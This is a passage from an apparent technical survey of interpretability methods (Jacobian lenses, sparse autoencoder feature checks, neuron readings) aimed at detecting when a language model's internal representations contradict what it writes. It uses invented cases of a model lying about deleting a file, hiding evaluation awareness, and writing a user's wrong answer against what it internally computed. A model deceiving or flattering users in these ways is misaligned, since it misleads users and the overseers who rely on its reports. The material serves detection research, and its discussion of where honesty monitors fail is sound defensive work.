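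The tuned lens also helps little in reading a single feature in an early layer. In Claude's early layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant c(ℓ), which is the same for every input and so cannot show what one feature promotes. Without the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a change at one layer affects the final layer. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, each of which gives the change in one output number per unit of change in one input number. For each layer ℓ, the Anthropic researchers computed

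J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here t is the position where the change occurs, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over these positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The reading is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

To read an SAE feature, a researcher replaces h with the feature's decoder direction and ranks the tokens by score.

The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If later layers always add (−1, 1) in response to a feature with direction (1, 0), the feature's total effect on the final vector is (0, 1). The J-lens would rank tokens by their match with (0, 1), whereas the logit lens would use (1, 0), even though later layers cancel it.

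The slopes for a single prompt reflect both a direction's usual effect and effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts should leave mainly the usual effect. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can also show words that the model may output several tokens later.

On the Mars question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On each of six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, it identified those steps more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. On the questions with several steps, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the researchers regard as an advantage because they were looking for content other than the next token.

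Most of the computation goes into the slopes, which take one backward pass per prompt for each number in the residual stream. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 numbers, 100 prompts would require about 410,000 passes, though a computer can run many at once. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty, reports that the suggested number of prompts in the public code is roughly 100. In Claude, the lens outperformed competing methods with only ten prompts. Once someone has computed J(ℓ), each reading takes little more than one extra matrix multiplication.

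### The J-space

In the J-lens, every token has its own direction in the residual stream at each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the direction for token w as J(ℓ)ᵀ Γ u(w), where Γ contains the gains of the final normalisation. A vector that extends further along this direction gives w a higher score.

The token directions outnumber the stream's dimensions, and together they can usually reproduce any vector in the stream. The J-space is therefore defined as only those vectors that a few token directions can produce when added with positive weights. The limit is usually 25 directions, about the number that the researchers found meaningfully active at once.

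The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance of Claude's activations, but it had a large influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split each item's vector into a J-space part, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They scaled the two parts to the same size and separately exchanged each for the corresponding part of another item's vector. The new item appeared in the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials when they exchanged the J-space parts, compared with 5% when they exchanged the remainders.

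This matters for SAEs because they are trained to explain variance. An SAE with a good reconstruction score could in principle miss much of what most affects the model's output.

### Which SAE features lie in the J-space

SAEs find some J-space features. To identify them, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* passes each decoder direction through the J-lens and calculates the excess kurtosis of the token scores. This number is zero for normally distributed scores and high when a few tokens score far above the rest. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, ten tokens with scores 20 times the typical spread would give an excess kurtosis of about 15.

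One feature, labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", had a kurtosis of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. Its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model was not about to output "limit". Features for the loop variable in a countdown loop and the first digit of a page range in a citation had kurtosis values of only 0.3 and 0.5, and their top tokens had no apparent connection to what activated them.

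A feature that predicts the next word can also have high kurtosis. The researchers called a feature "motor" if the actual next token was among its top ten lens tokens in more than 10% of its strongest activations. Without motor features, the share that passed the kurtosis threshold peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. The exact share depends on the threshold, but most features clearly fell outside the J-space. Those inside it tended to activate more strongly than average.

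For most features, then, the top J-lens tokens are weak evidence of what the feature means, and comparing them with the model's output would produce meaningless mismatches. Checking the kurtosis first takes little computation and excludes many of these features.

The next layer's MLP amplified high-kurtosis features more than others, and in the early part of the middle band it amplified the top 1% even more than the J-lens directions. The researchers suggest that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, because each J-lens direction has to correspond to a single token.

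### What the average slope estimates

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, asked what averaging the slopes amounts to mathematically. They treat the rest of the network as a function f that turns a vector h into the average final vector at the same and later positions. If h follows a normal distribution, then

average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit to f, so in this case the J-lens is the best linear prediction of the model's future final vectors, apart from a constant.

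Whether a function's average slope matches the slope of its best-fitting line can depend on how its input is distributed. For example, f(h) = h³ has slope 3h². If h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is always close to either 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but f(h) is close to h, so the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.

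In Qwen3-8B, the errors caused by non-normal vectors and by the network's curvature both shrank towards the last layers. This could explain why the J-lens fails in early layers.

The result explains less about why the J-lens works in Claude's middle layers. Its readings there were very different from those of the tuned lens, which is also a linear predictor. One might expect the two to be similar if the J-lens worked well because it approximates the best linear prediction. Some of the difference could arise because the tuned lens predicts only the next token, but the J-lens may also work partly because it departs from the best fit. A fitted predictor can use anything that usually accompanies a concept, such as the likely answer to a question about it, whereas a slope measures what changes when only the concept's own direction changes.

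### Removing noisy positions

Yan and colleagues also found that a small fraction of position pairs contributed most of the total effect in the average. Many of these pairs matched a position with itself or a neighbour. Others involved a few special positions that influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

This suggested leaving out the weak pairs. The researchers counted the combinations of layer and position where an expected intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, though the count for multi-step factual questions did not improve. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered the average to 16.5.

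A lens built only from each position's effect on itself scored 17.1, nearly as high as the original J-lens, so most of what the J-lens detected in this model did not require information about later positions. That weakens the idea that the lens works mainly by identifying words the model might produce later, at least for a model of this size.

The J++ lens addresses the same problem by grouping similar activations at each layer, computing a separate Jacobian for each group, and combining the Jacobians using learned weights (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens also replaces ordinary gradients with layerwise relevance propagation, a different rule for tracing effects backwards through a network. An earlier variant, the R-lens, introduced this change. A final filter removes tokens that appear for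 no good reason.

The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace J(ℓ) without any other change. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but present the work as preliminary.

### Reading both sides of a feature

Anthropic's researchers designed the J-lens mainly to read whole activation vectors, whereas *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method specifically for SAE features. According to the team's slides from Hanyang University, the logit lens gives scattered word fragments for many features, especially in early layers, because it includes only the feature's direct effect. Query Lens uses Jacobians to include the indirect effects as well, which arise when the feature changes the output of later layers.

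Lee and colleagues also interpret the encoder. They treat a feature as a pair, with the encoder direction as a key and the decoder direction as a value, so each feature can have one list of tokens that activate it and another of tokens it promotes.

With both lists, a researcher could tell that the Gemma feature described earlier completes "et al." and does not detect "al".

### Splitting a token into its senses

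A token score can be ambiguous even when the lens is accurate, because a word with several meanings has only one row in the unembedding matrix. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, trained an SAE on these rows instead of on activations. It describes each token's row as a sum of a few shared directions, called readout features, plus an error. For a vector h that a lens has prepared for the unembedding, readout feature j contributes

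c(j) = β(j) × (h · q(j))

to a logit difference. Here q(j) is the direction of the readout feature, and β(j) is how much more of it token A's row contains than token B's.

Their example is the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". In Qwen3.5-2B, the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The readout features contributed 20.43 to this difference and the error contributed −0.06, with the largest contributions coming from features related to software defects. The same calculation works for an SAE feature of the residual stream, with its decoder direction in place of h. It could show whether a feature promotes "bug" through the software sense or the insect sense.

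For 20 ambiguous words, eight readout features per sense identified the right sense in new sentences with 89.9% accuracy in the same model, compared with 95.8% for a classifier using the whole vector. The breakdown is not always this accurate. In six models, 72% to 81% of the reconstructed logit differences had the right sign and an error of less than half the true value. In the small Gemma-4-E2B, replacing the unembedding with its reconstruction preserved the top token only 33% of the time.

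He and colleagues also found that the text used to fit a lens affects the words it shows. In Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian lenses fitted on English and Chinese text gave different top tokens on every prompt at one layer. Two lenses fitted on different text in the same language gave different top tokens on at most 10% of prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses gave different top tokens on up to 87% of prompts, yet at one layer the same readout feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens on 81%.

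When Claude answered a Chinese question about the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. The Anthropic researchers saw this as evidence that the model "thinks in English". When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the Chinese answer changed to "long", which shows that the directions carried the meaning the model used. But a lens fitted on Chinese text might have labelled the same directions with Chinese words.

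### Concepts, contexts and layers that token lists miss

The lenses described here show only single tokens. In a scenario about blackmail, the J-lens showed "black", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". The template lens gets around this by using a direction for each of about 12,700 whole words. Claude wrote passages that lead up to each word, and the average activation at the end of those passages gave the word's direction. The template lens could read "blackmail" directly and was no less accurate on longer words. However, it needs a few hundred forward passes per word and sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

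A list of words also leaves out how they relate to one another. If the top tokens include "file", "deleted" and "never", the model might represent a file that nobody ever deleted, or a deleted file that it never mentioned to the user. The results also depend on which words a researcher looks for. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a longer word list raised the J-lens's median score for predicting a model's behaviour from 0.531 to 0.717, where 0.5 is chance.

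Averaging over prompts can hide effects that depend on context. Suppose a feature raises the logit of "yes" by 2 after ordinary questions and lowers it by 2 after negated ones. If both are equally common, the average effect is zero, and the J-lens shows no connection between the feature and "yes". To measure the effect in one particular text, a researcher can compute the slope of the "yes" logit with respect to the feature on that text alone, which takes a single backward pass.

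In the last layers, the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens (J-lens) all show the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists this among the J-lens's limitations. When a feature in these layers promotes the token the model writes, the match is nearly automatic and is weak evidence about whether the model represented something else earlier. The J-lens paper locates the start of these layers from statistics and has no independent definition of it.

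For features in the last layers, the logit lens is usually good enough. For those in the middle layers, the J-lens or J++ lens is a better choice. The table compares the methods as ways of reading an SAE feature:

| Method | What it reads | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Tokens that the feature raises directly | One matrix multiplication | Anything later layers do in response |
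| Tuned lens | The output that the model will probably reach | Training on about 66 million tokens | Intermediate steps, and most early features |
| J-lens | Words that the feature usually makes more likely, now or later | Backward passes on 10 to 1,000 prompts, once per model | Multi-token concepts, effects that vary with context, early layers |
| J++ lens | The same, with fewer noisy positions | The J-lens's cost, plus grouping activations and learning weights | Effects that vary with context, since it still uses one matrix per layer |
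| Query Lens | Tokens that activate the feature and tokens it promotes, including through later layers | Jacobians as well as the weights | Concepts without a single token |
| Sparse Readout Prism | The word senses behind a token's score | Training an SAE on the unembedding matrix | Anything the underlying lens misses, and about a quarter of logit differences |
| Liu and Deng's weight-based method | Input tokens, output tokens and effects on the next layer's attention | A few matrix multiplications, with no text | Effects through layers beyond the next one |

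## Checking that features are real and correctly labelled

The claim that a model represents deception while writing something innocent depends on a feature labelled "deception". Another language model usually guesses the label from a small sample of passages. Even a good guess doesn't show that the original model learned the feature in training, or that a second SAE would contain it.

### How features get their labels

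Researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE and save the passages where each feature is most active. They show some of these passages to a language model and ask what the tokens where the feature is active have in common. They then test the answer on other passages.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes three ways of scoring a label. In simulation, a model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so most researchers now use simpler tests. In detection, a judge model uses the label to pick out the passages where the feature should be active. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the judge model assesses whether the highlighted tokens fit the label.

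Feature labels typically get mediocre scores. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled every feature in SAEs with 32,768 features each. They tested each label on 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it was inactive. The average detection score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, and only a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8.

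### Talk of lying and lying

A label can also score well and still be wrong in the way that matters most for honesty. Suppose a feature like the one described earlier fires mainly on the word "lie". Its strongest passages might include a courtroom accusation, a scene from a novel and advice on spotting liars, and a labelling model could reasonably call it "deception". The label would score highly because nearly all the active passages in the scoring test would concern deception and nearly all the inactive ones would not. But the test would contain almost no lies that don't mention lying, because such lies are rare in ordinary text and nobody has marked them, so it would not show whether the feature fires on them.

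To tell the two possibilities apart, a researcher needs passages in which lying and the mention of lying vary separately:

| | Mentions lying | Doesn't mention lying |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker lies | "I'm not lying, nobody deleted the file", after deleting it | "Nobody deleted the file", after deleting it |
| The speaker is honest | "The witness lied about the file", when the witness did | "Nobody deleted the file", when nobody did |

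A set of examples that includes both lies and true statements on each topic can distinguish a feature for lying from a feature for the topic. The set should also include honest mistakes, because a feature for false statements would also separate the lies from the true statements.

Scoring tests usually use similar numbers of positive and negative examples, which makes the problem look easier than it is when positives are rare. Suppose a feature correctly classifies 95% of lies and 95% of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. The feature would flag about 50 honest replies for each lie, so only about 2% of the flagged replies would be lies.

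Labels based on what activates a unit can also miss what the unit does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the token "John" both in passages about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in passages about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its automatically generated description covers only what activates it and leaves out the name. The same can happen with an SAE feature, so it's worth reading its output tokens as well as its label.

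### What an SAE finds in a model with random weights

If SAEs trained on an untrained network also produce features with good labels, then good labels can't be evidence that a feature reflects learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics* tested whether this happens, using the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers compared each trained model with several randomised versions. Some versions had random numbers of the same mean and variance in place of all the weights, some kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and some used the model's own weights from before training. As a control, the researchers also ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred.

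One study trained TopK SAEs on trained and randomised language models, using 100 million tokens, and scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped at all the layers tested, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models. The SAEs often explained a similar share of the variance in both kinds of model.

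The control suggests that the high scores come from tokens having consistent vectors. A random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for "Manhattan", and the label "the word Manhattan" will be accurate. When the embeddings change at every occurrence, the SAE has no consistent pattern to find, so no feature can be labelled this way.

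The entropy of a feature's activation across vocabulary items did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. The researchers added up each feature's activation on each vocabulary item across its strongest examples, then calculated the entropy of the resulting shares. This entropy is low for a feature that fires on only a few items. It rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy counts as evidence only together with an accurate label.

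An average label score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything beyond vocabulary, although these results don't show that the features of trained models are artefacts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Choosing unusually varied activation vectors for training gave better label scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons. However, random sampling better preserved the model's predictions when the SAE's output replaced the residual stream.

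### Agreement between SAEs

Another test is to train a second SAE on the same data from a different random starting point and look for the same feature. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each, which is far above chance.

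Two SAEs for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

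These figures are for MLP outputs. The residual stream SAEs agreed even less than the MLP ones in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but its partner in the other SAE had a cosine of 0.10 and seemed unrelated to law. The model presumably represents such citations whichever SAE one trains, so the other SAE either missed a real pattern or divided it up differently. A missing partner is therefore weak evidence that a feature is spurious, and better evidence that any single SAE leaves things out.

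Ghosh and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects agreement between residual-stream SAEs by comparing SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the stream nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched a feature in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A good reconstruction score evidently doesn't mean that the features have stopped changing with more data, which matters for anyone training an SAE on little data for a new model.

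According to Ghosh and colleagues, later work by Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that reappear from one SAE to the next. If so, the subspaces are real, but the particular axes inside them are partly arbitrary. A researcher with an unstable "deception" feature might do better to use the whole subspace than to rely on the label of one axis.

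Public SAE suites can give misleading results on this test. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Features may match across its layers partly for that reason, so they don't independently confirm one another.

### Splitting and absorption

A stable, well-labelled feature can still fail to fire when it should, because a more specific feature has absorbed some of its cases.

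Suppose every word beginning with L adds a vector p of length 1 to the stream, and "lion" also adds a perpendicular vector q of the same length. An SAE with one feature for p and one for q represents "lion" with two activations of 1. But if the "lion" feature points halfway between p and q, it can produce p + q by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the sum of the activations has fallen from 2 to 1.41 and only one feature is active. The "starts with L" feature now activates on "lamp" and "letter" but doesn't activate on "lion".

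Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that the incentive for absorption is general. When one feature occurs only together with a broader one, more absorption steadily lowers the sparsity loss while the reconstruction stays exact. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the 500-million-token reference.

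The cases a "deception" feature misses are therefore not random. If the SAE has a more specific feature for denying a mistake, the general one may not activate when a model denies deleting a file. In a wide SAE, splitting may leave only several narrow features and no general one. A sensible precaution is to find the features most active on known lies of different kinds, whatever their labels, and group those that recur. A probe trained on the original vectors can then show which cases the group still misses.

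### Features that are active almost everywhere

Some features cause the opposite problem by firing on a tenth or more of all tokens. Many researchers suspected that these dense features were by-products of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary features, the dense ones came back. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, so the density seems to come from the residual stream itself.

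Most of the densest features also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. This makes sense for a quantity that is always present and can be positive or negative, because an SAE's activations can't be negative, so the SAE needs one feature for each sign.

Sun and colleagues assigned functions to many of these features. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others, near the output, raise or lower the scores of tokens that share a first letter. For one such feature, 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Another group hardly affects individual tokens but changes how certain the model's predictions are. These features lie in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, but they lengthen the vector, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits. Ablating one pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and the effect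 was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation fixed.

The features that are hardest to label have no fixed meaning, so a single label can't describe what they do. In layer 12, one pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along the most responsive pairs of this kind and asked a judge which side's examples each continuation resembled. The judge was unsure roughly 2% to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts.

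Dense features are mostly real, but they aren't necessarily useful for finding mismatches between the model's features and its tokens. A feature that tracks sentence position differs from the output token nearly everywhere, so including it would add a constant amount of meaningless disagreement.

### A checklist for one feature

The table applies these tests to a feature labelled "deception". Paulo and Belrose used the 0.7 cosine cutoff, and Sun and colleagues used the 10% density cutoff. The other thresholds are rules of thumb, and a study with higher stakes should set stricter ones.

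| Test | Pass criterion | If the feature fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score the label on unseen passages, including weak activations | Detection score of at least 0.8 | The label is vague, or the feature has several uses |
| Compare lies that don't mention lying with honest passages that do | Higher activation on the lie in at least 90% of pairs | The feature probably represents the topic |
| Run it on natural text with lies at a realistic frequency | At least half of the flagged passages are lies | It may still be useful for choosing passages to read |
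| Repeat the comparison with an SAE trained on a randomised model | No feature there does as well | Surface differences between the passages explain the result |
| Look for it in an SAE trained from another seed | Same partner by encoder and decoder, with both cosines at least 0.7 | Use the subspace or a probe, and don't rely on this one axis |
| Check known cases for absorption | The feature or its family fires on at least 90% of those a probe detects | Silence means nothing |
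| Measure how often it fires | Fewer than 10% of tokens | Find out what it tracks before including it |

The randomised model is worth testing even though it can't lie, because its attention heads still mix in earlier tokens. One of its features might therefore separate "after deleting it" from "when nobody did" by their wording alone. If so, the passages need rewriting.

### The case for reading neurons directly

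These checks are necessary because an SAE is a second network that may introduce patterns of its own. Researchers accepted that drawback because the model's own neurons seemed unreadable. During 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing a model's computations.

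The argument drew wide attention in October, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how weak an activation the audit includes and on what counts as a single function. Even so, the contrast with earlier work is large. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their small model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

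According to Cammarata, a neuron extends what it detects to related cases as it learns. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected a mixture of unrelated things.

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages where a neuron fired. That is an easy comparison, for the reasons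 given above. A stricter test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This gave 73% of the achievable recovery from the effects of removing the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap studied what MLP neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. Each neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, which the researchers interpreted with the J-lens. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

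The 1% figure is based on what a neuron contributes, not on how many unrelated kinds of text it responds to. The "John" neuron responds to password cracking and to the Gospels, so it is polysemantic by the older definition, but it contributes the same thing in both cases. The finding is therefore compatible with the older observations. It also has the same limits as the J-lens, such as its reliance on single tokens.

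The sparsity result may not generalise as well as it first appears. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The model Goodfire tested also has a shared MLP that processes every token, which Goodfire left intact. If the shared MLP's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%.

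The neuron results matter less for residual-stream SAEs than the debate around them might suggest, because the stream has no neurons to read instead of training a dictionary. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that packing features tightly in both would create too much interference. If that is right, the stream can have superposition even when the neurons don't, so an SAE for the stream still solves a real problem.

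Neurons can still help to check such an SAE. If a feature labelled "deletion" is active at layer 20, a researcher can look at which neurons in earlier layers wrote in its direction and whether their descriptions relate to deletion. This won't explain every feature, because attention heads also write to the stream, and they bring in the facts from earlier in the text. A description in terms of neurons is also much longer. The 286,000 neurons are spread over all of Gemma 3's layers, whereas a Gemma Scope 2 SAE typically describes a token at one layer with 10 to 150 features.

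Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons, without any training, generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons.

### A theory of atomic features

If SAEs from different seeds learn different features, one might conclude that a model has no definite set of features to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it could have one anyway, which in effect answers those who would give up on learned dictionaries. They assume that a representation is a sum of atomic features,

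f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + z_M(x) a_M

where each a is a fixed direction, each z is zero or positive, and at most K of the z's are non-zero for any text x. They prove that if texts combine the features richly enough, this dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that fits every text exactly must use at least 2K features on some of them. This would supply a condition that Ghosh and colleagues needed for their own proof that SAEs trained on different amounts of data eventually agree, namely that there is only one best dictionary to agree on.

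Real SAEs have far fewer entries than there are atoms. The theory predicts that a dictionary of size m recovers the most common ones. With suitable sparsity, it is certain to recover atom i if

p(i) ≥ C × T(m)

where p(i) is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these frequencies for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

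Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models from Google and Nvidia. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method of finding important directions, the shared portion was at most 15% and mostly 0%.

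These results look more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two sets don't necessarily conflict, because the share of features can fall while the number rises. For example, 42% of Paulo and Belrose's 32,768 features is about 13,800, and 30% of their 131,072 is about 39,300. These figures come from different models, so they show only that the two descriptions could both be true.

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough SAE. In the SAE with 512 features, a feature for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% in the SAE with 2,048 features, because a separate "ab" feature covered most of those examples, and rose to 95% in the one with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per text as the largest. If a "deception" feature seems to have split,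 it may therefore be better to try an SAE with more active features per text than a wider one.

No one yet knows whether any of this holds in a residual stream, and Peng and colleagues describe testing it as a natural next step. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text and is trained to place similar texts close together. A residual stream has a vector at every token, which must also carry the token itself, its position and the prediction of the next token. Dense features, for instance, fit poorly with a theory in which every atom is active on a small share of inputs.

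The guarantee also favours common features, and a feature for the model's own lying may be very rare in the text used to train an SAE. Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as frequent as the most common. If C were 1, an SAE with 131,072 features would be guaranteed to recover only about the 360 most common atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the theorem guarantees. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an SAE will recover a rare feature, so someone looking for a lying feature would do better to train the SAE on text that contains many lies.

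## Measuring a mismatch between internal features and output tokens

Once features have passed these checks, a researcher can use them to give each response a mismatch score. The score can measure support for an answer the model didn't write, the activity of a concept the text never expresses, the distance between a middle layer's predictions and the output, or the way predictions change from layer to layer. All four measures can be high even when a model is honest, so a score means little until the researcher compares it with scores on honest responses.

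### An answer the model represents but doesn't write

Suppose a user asks a model to add 15 and 9 and mentions that a friend got 48. The model writes "48". The researcher splits the logit of "24" minus the logit of "48" into contributions at the last layer, using the formula given earlier. All the numbers are invented, and the SAE's offset contributes nothing:

| Source | Contribution to logit(24) − logit(48) |
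|---|---|
| Features for the result of the sum | +3.6 |
| Features for the friend's answer | −4.8 |
| Reconstruction error | −0.3 |
| Total | −1.5 |

The total makes "48" about 4.5 times as likely as "24", since e^1.5 ≈ 4.5. The model represents the right answer, but the features for the friend's answer outweigh it. The +3.6 is the evidence for this mismatch. The total alone could not show it, because the total favours the written answer whenever a model writes its most likely token.

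That number needs a check, because a feature can contribute to the difference by raising "24" or by lowering "48". Another wrong answer, such as 25, helps to tell these apart. If the same features contributed +3.5 to the logit of "25" minus that of "48", their main effect would be to lower "48". A contribution of +0.2 would mean that they favour "24" in particular. (Some models write numbers one digit at a time, in which case the comparison is between "2" and "4".)

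Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, defines a related score for multiple-choice questions, using raw activations instead of SAE features. The idea comes from the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto takes questions that the model answers correctly, subtracts the average vector of the wrong options from the vector of the right one, and averages these differences to get a direction. The score r(j) measures how far the vector of option j extends along it. The mismatch is

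D = max over all options j of r(j) − r(written option)

In an invented example, the options 24, 48, 36 and 30 score 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model chooses 48, D is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1. D is zero when the model chooses the option with the highest score. For questions without listed options, Dingeto samples several answers from the model as candidates. At least one candidate almost always scores well, so the highest r(j) works better than D.

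Both methods detect information that favours an unwritten answer, but neither shows why the model didn't write it. A model can represent both answers and write the wrong one by mistake. The unwritten answer may also be an intermediate step. If the user had asked for twice the sum of 15 and 9, then 48 would be right, and features for 24 would be active because the model would use 24 to calculate it.

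### A concept the text never expresses

A model may also leave out a concept, such as its recognition that someone is testing it. Let A(c) be the combined activation of the features chosen for concept c, and let θ be a threshold. A reader, usually another language model, judges whether the text expresses c. A response counts as a mismatch if

A(c) > θ, and the text does not express c

The researcher has to decide whether "the text" includes the prompt. If the prompt mentions c, the features for c will probably be active just because the model has read it. A mismatch may also occur because the concept was a step that needed no mention, like "spider" in the question about legs, or because the reader missed a paraphrase.

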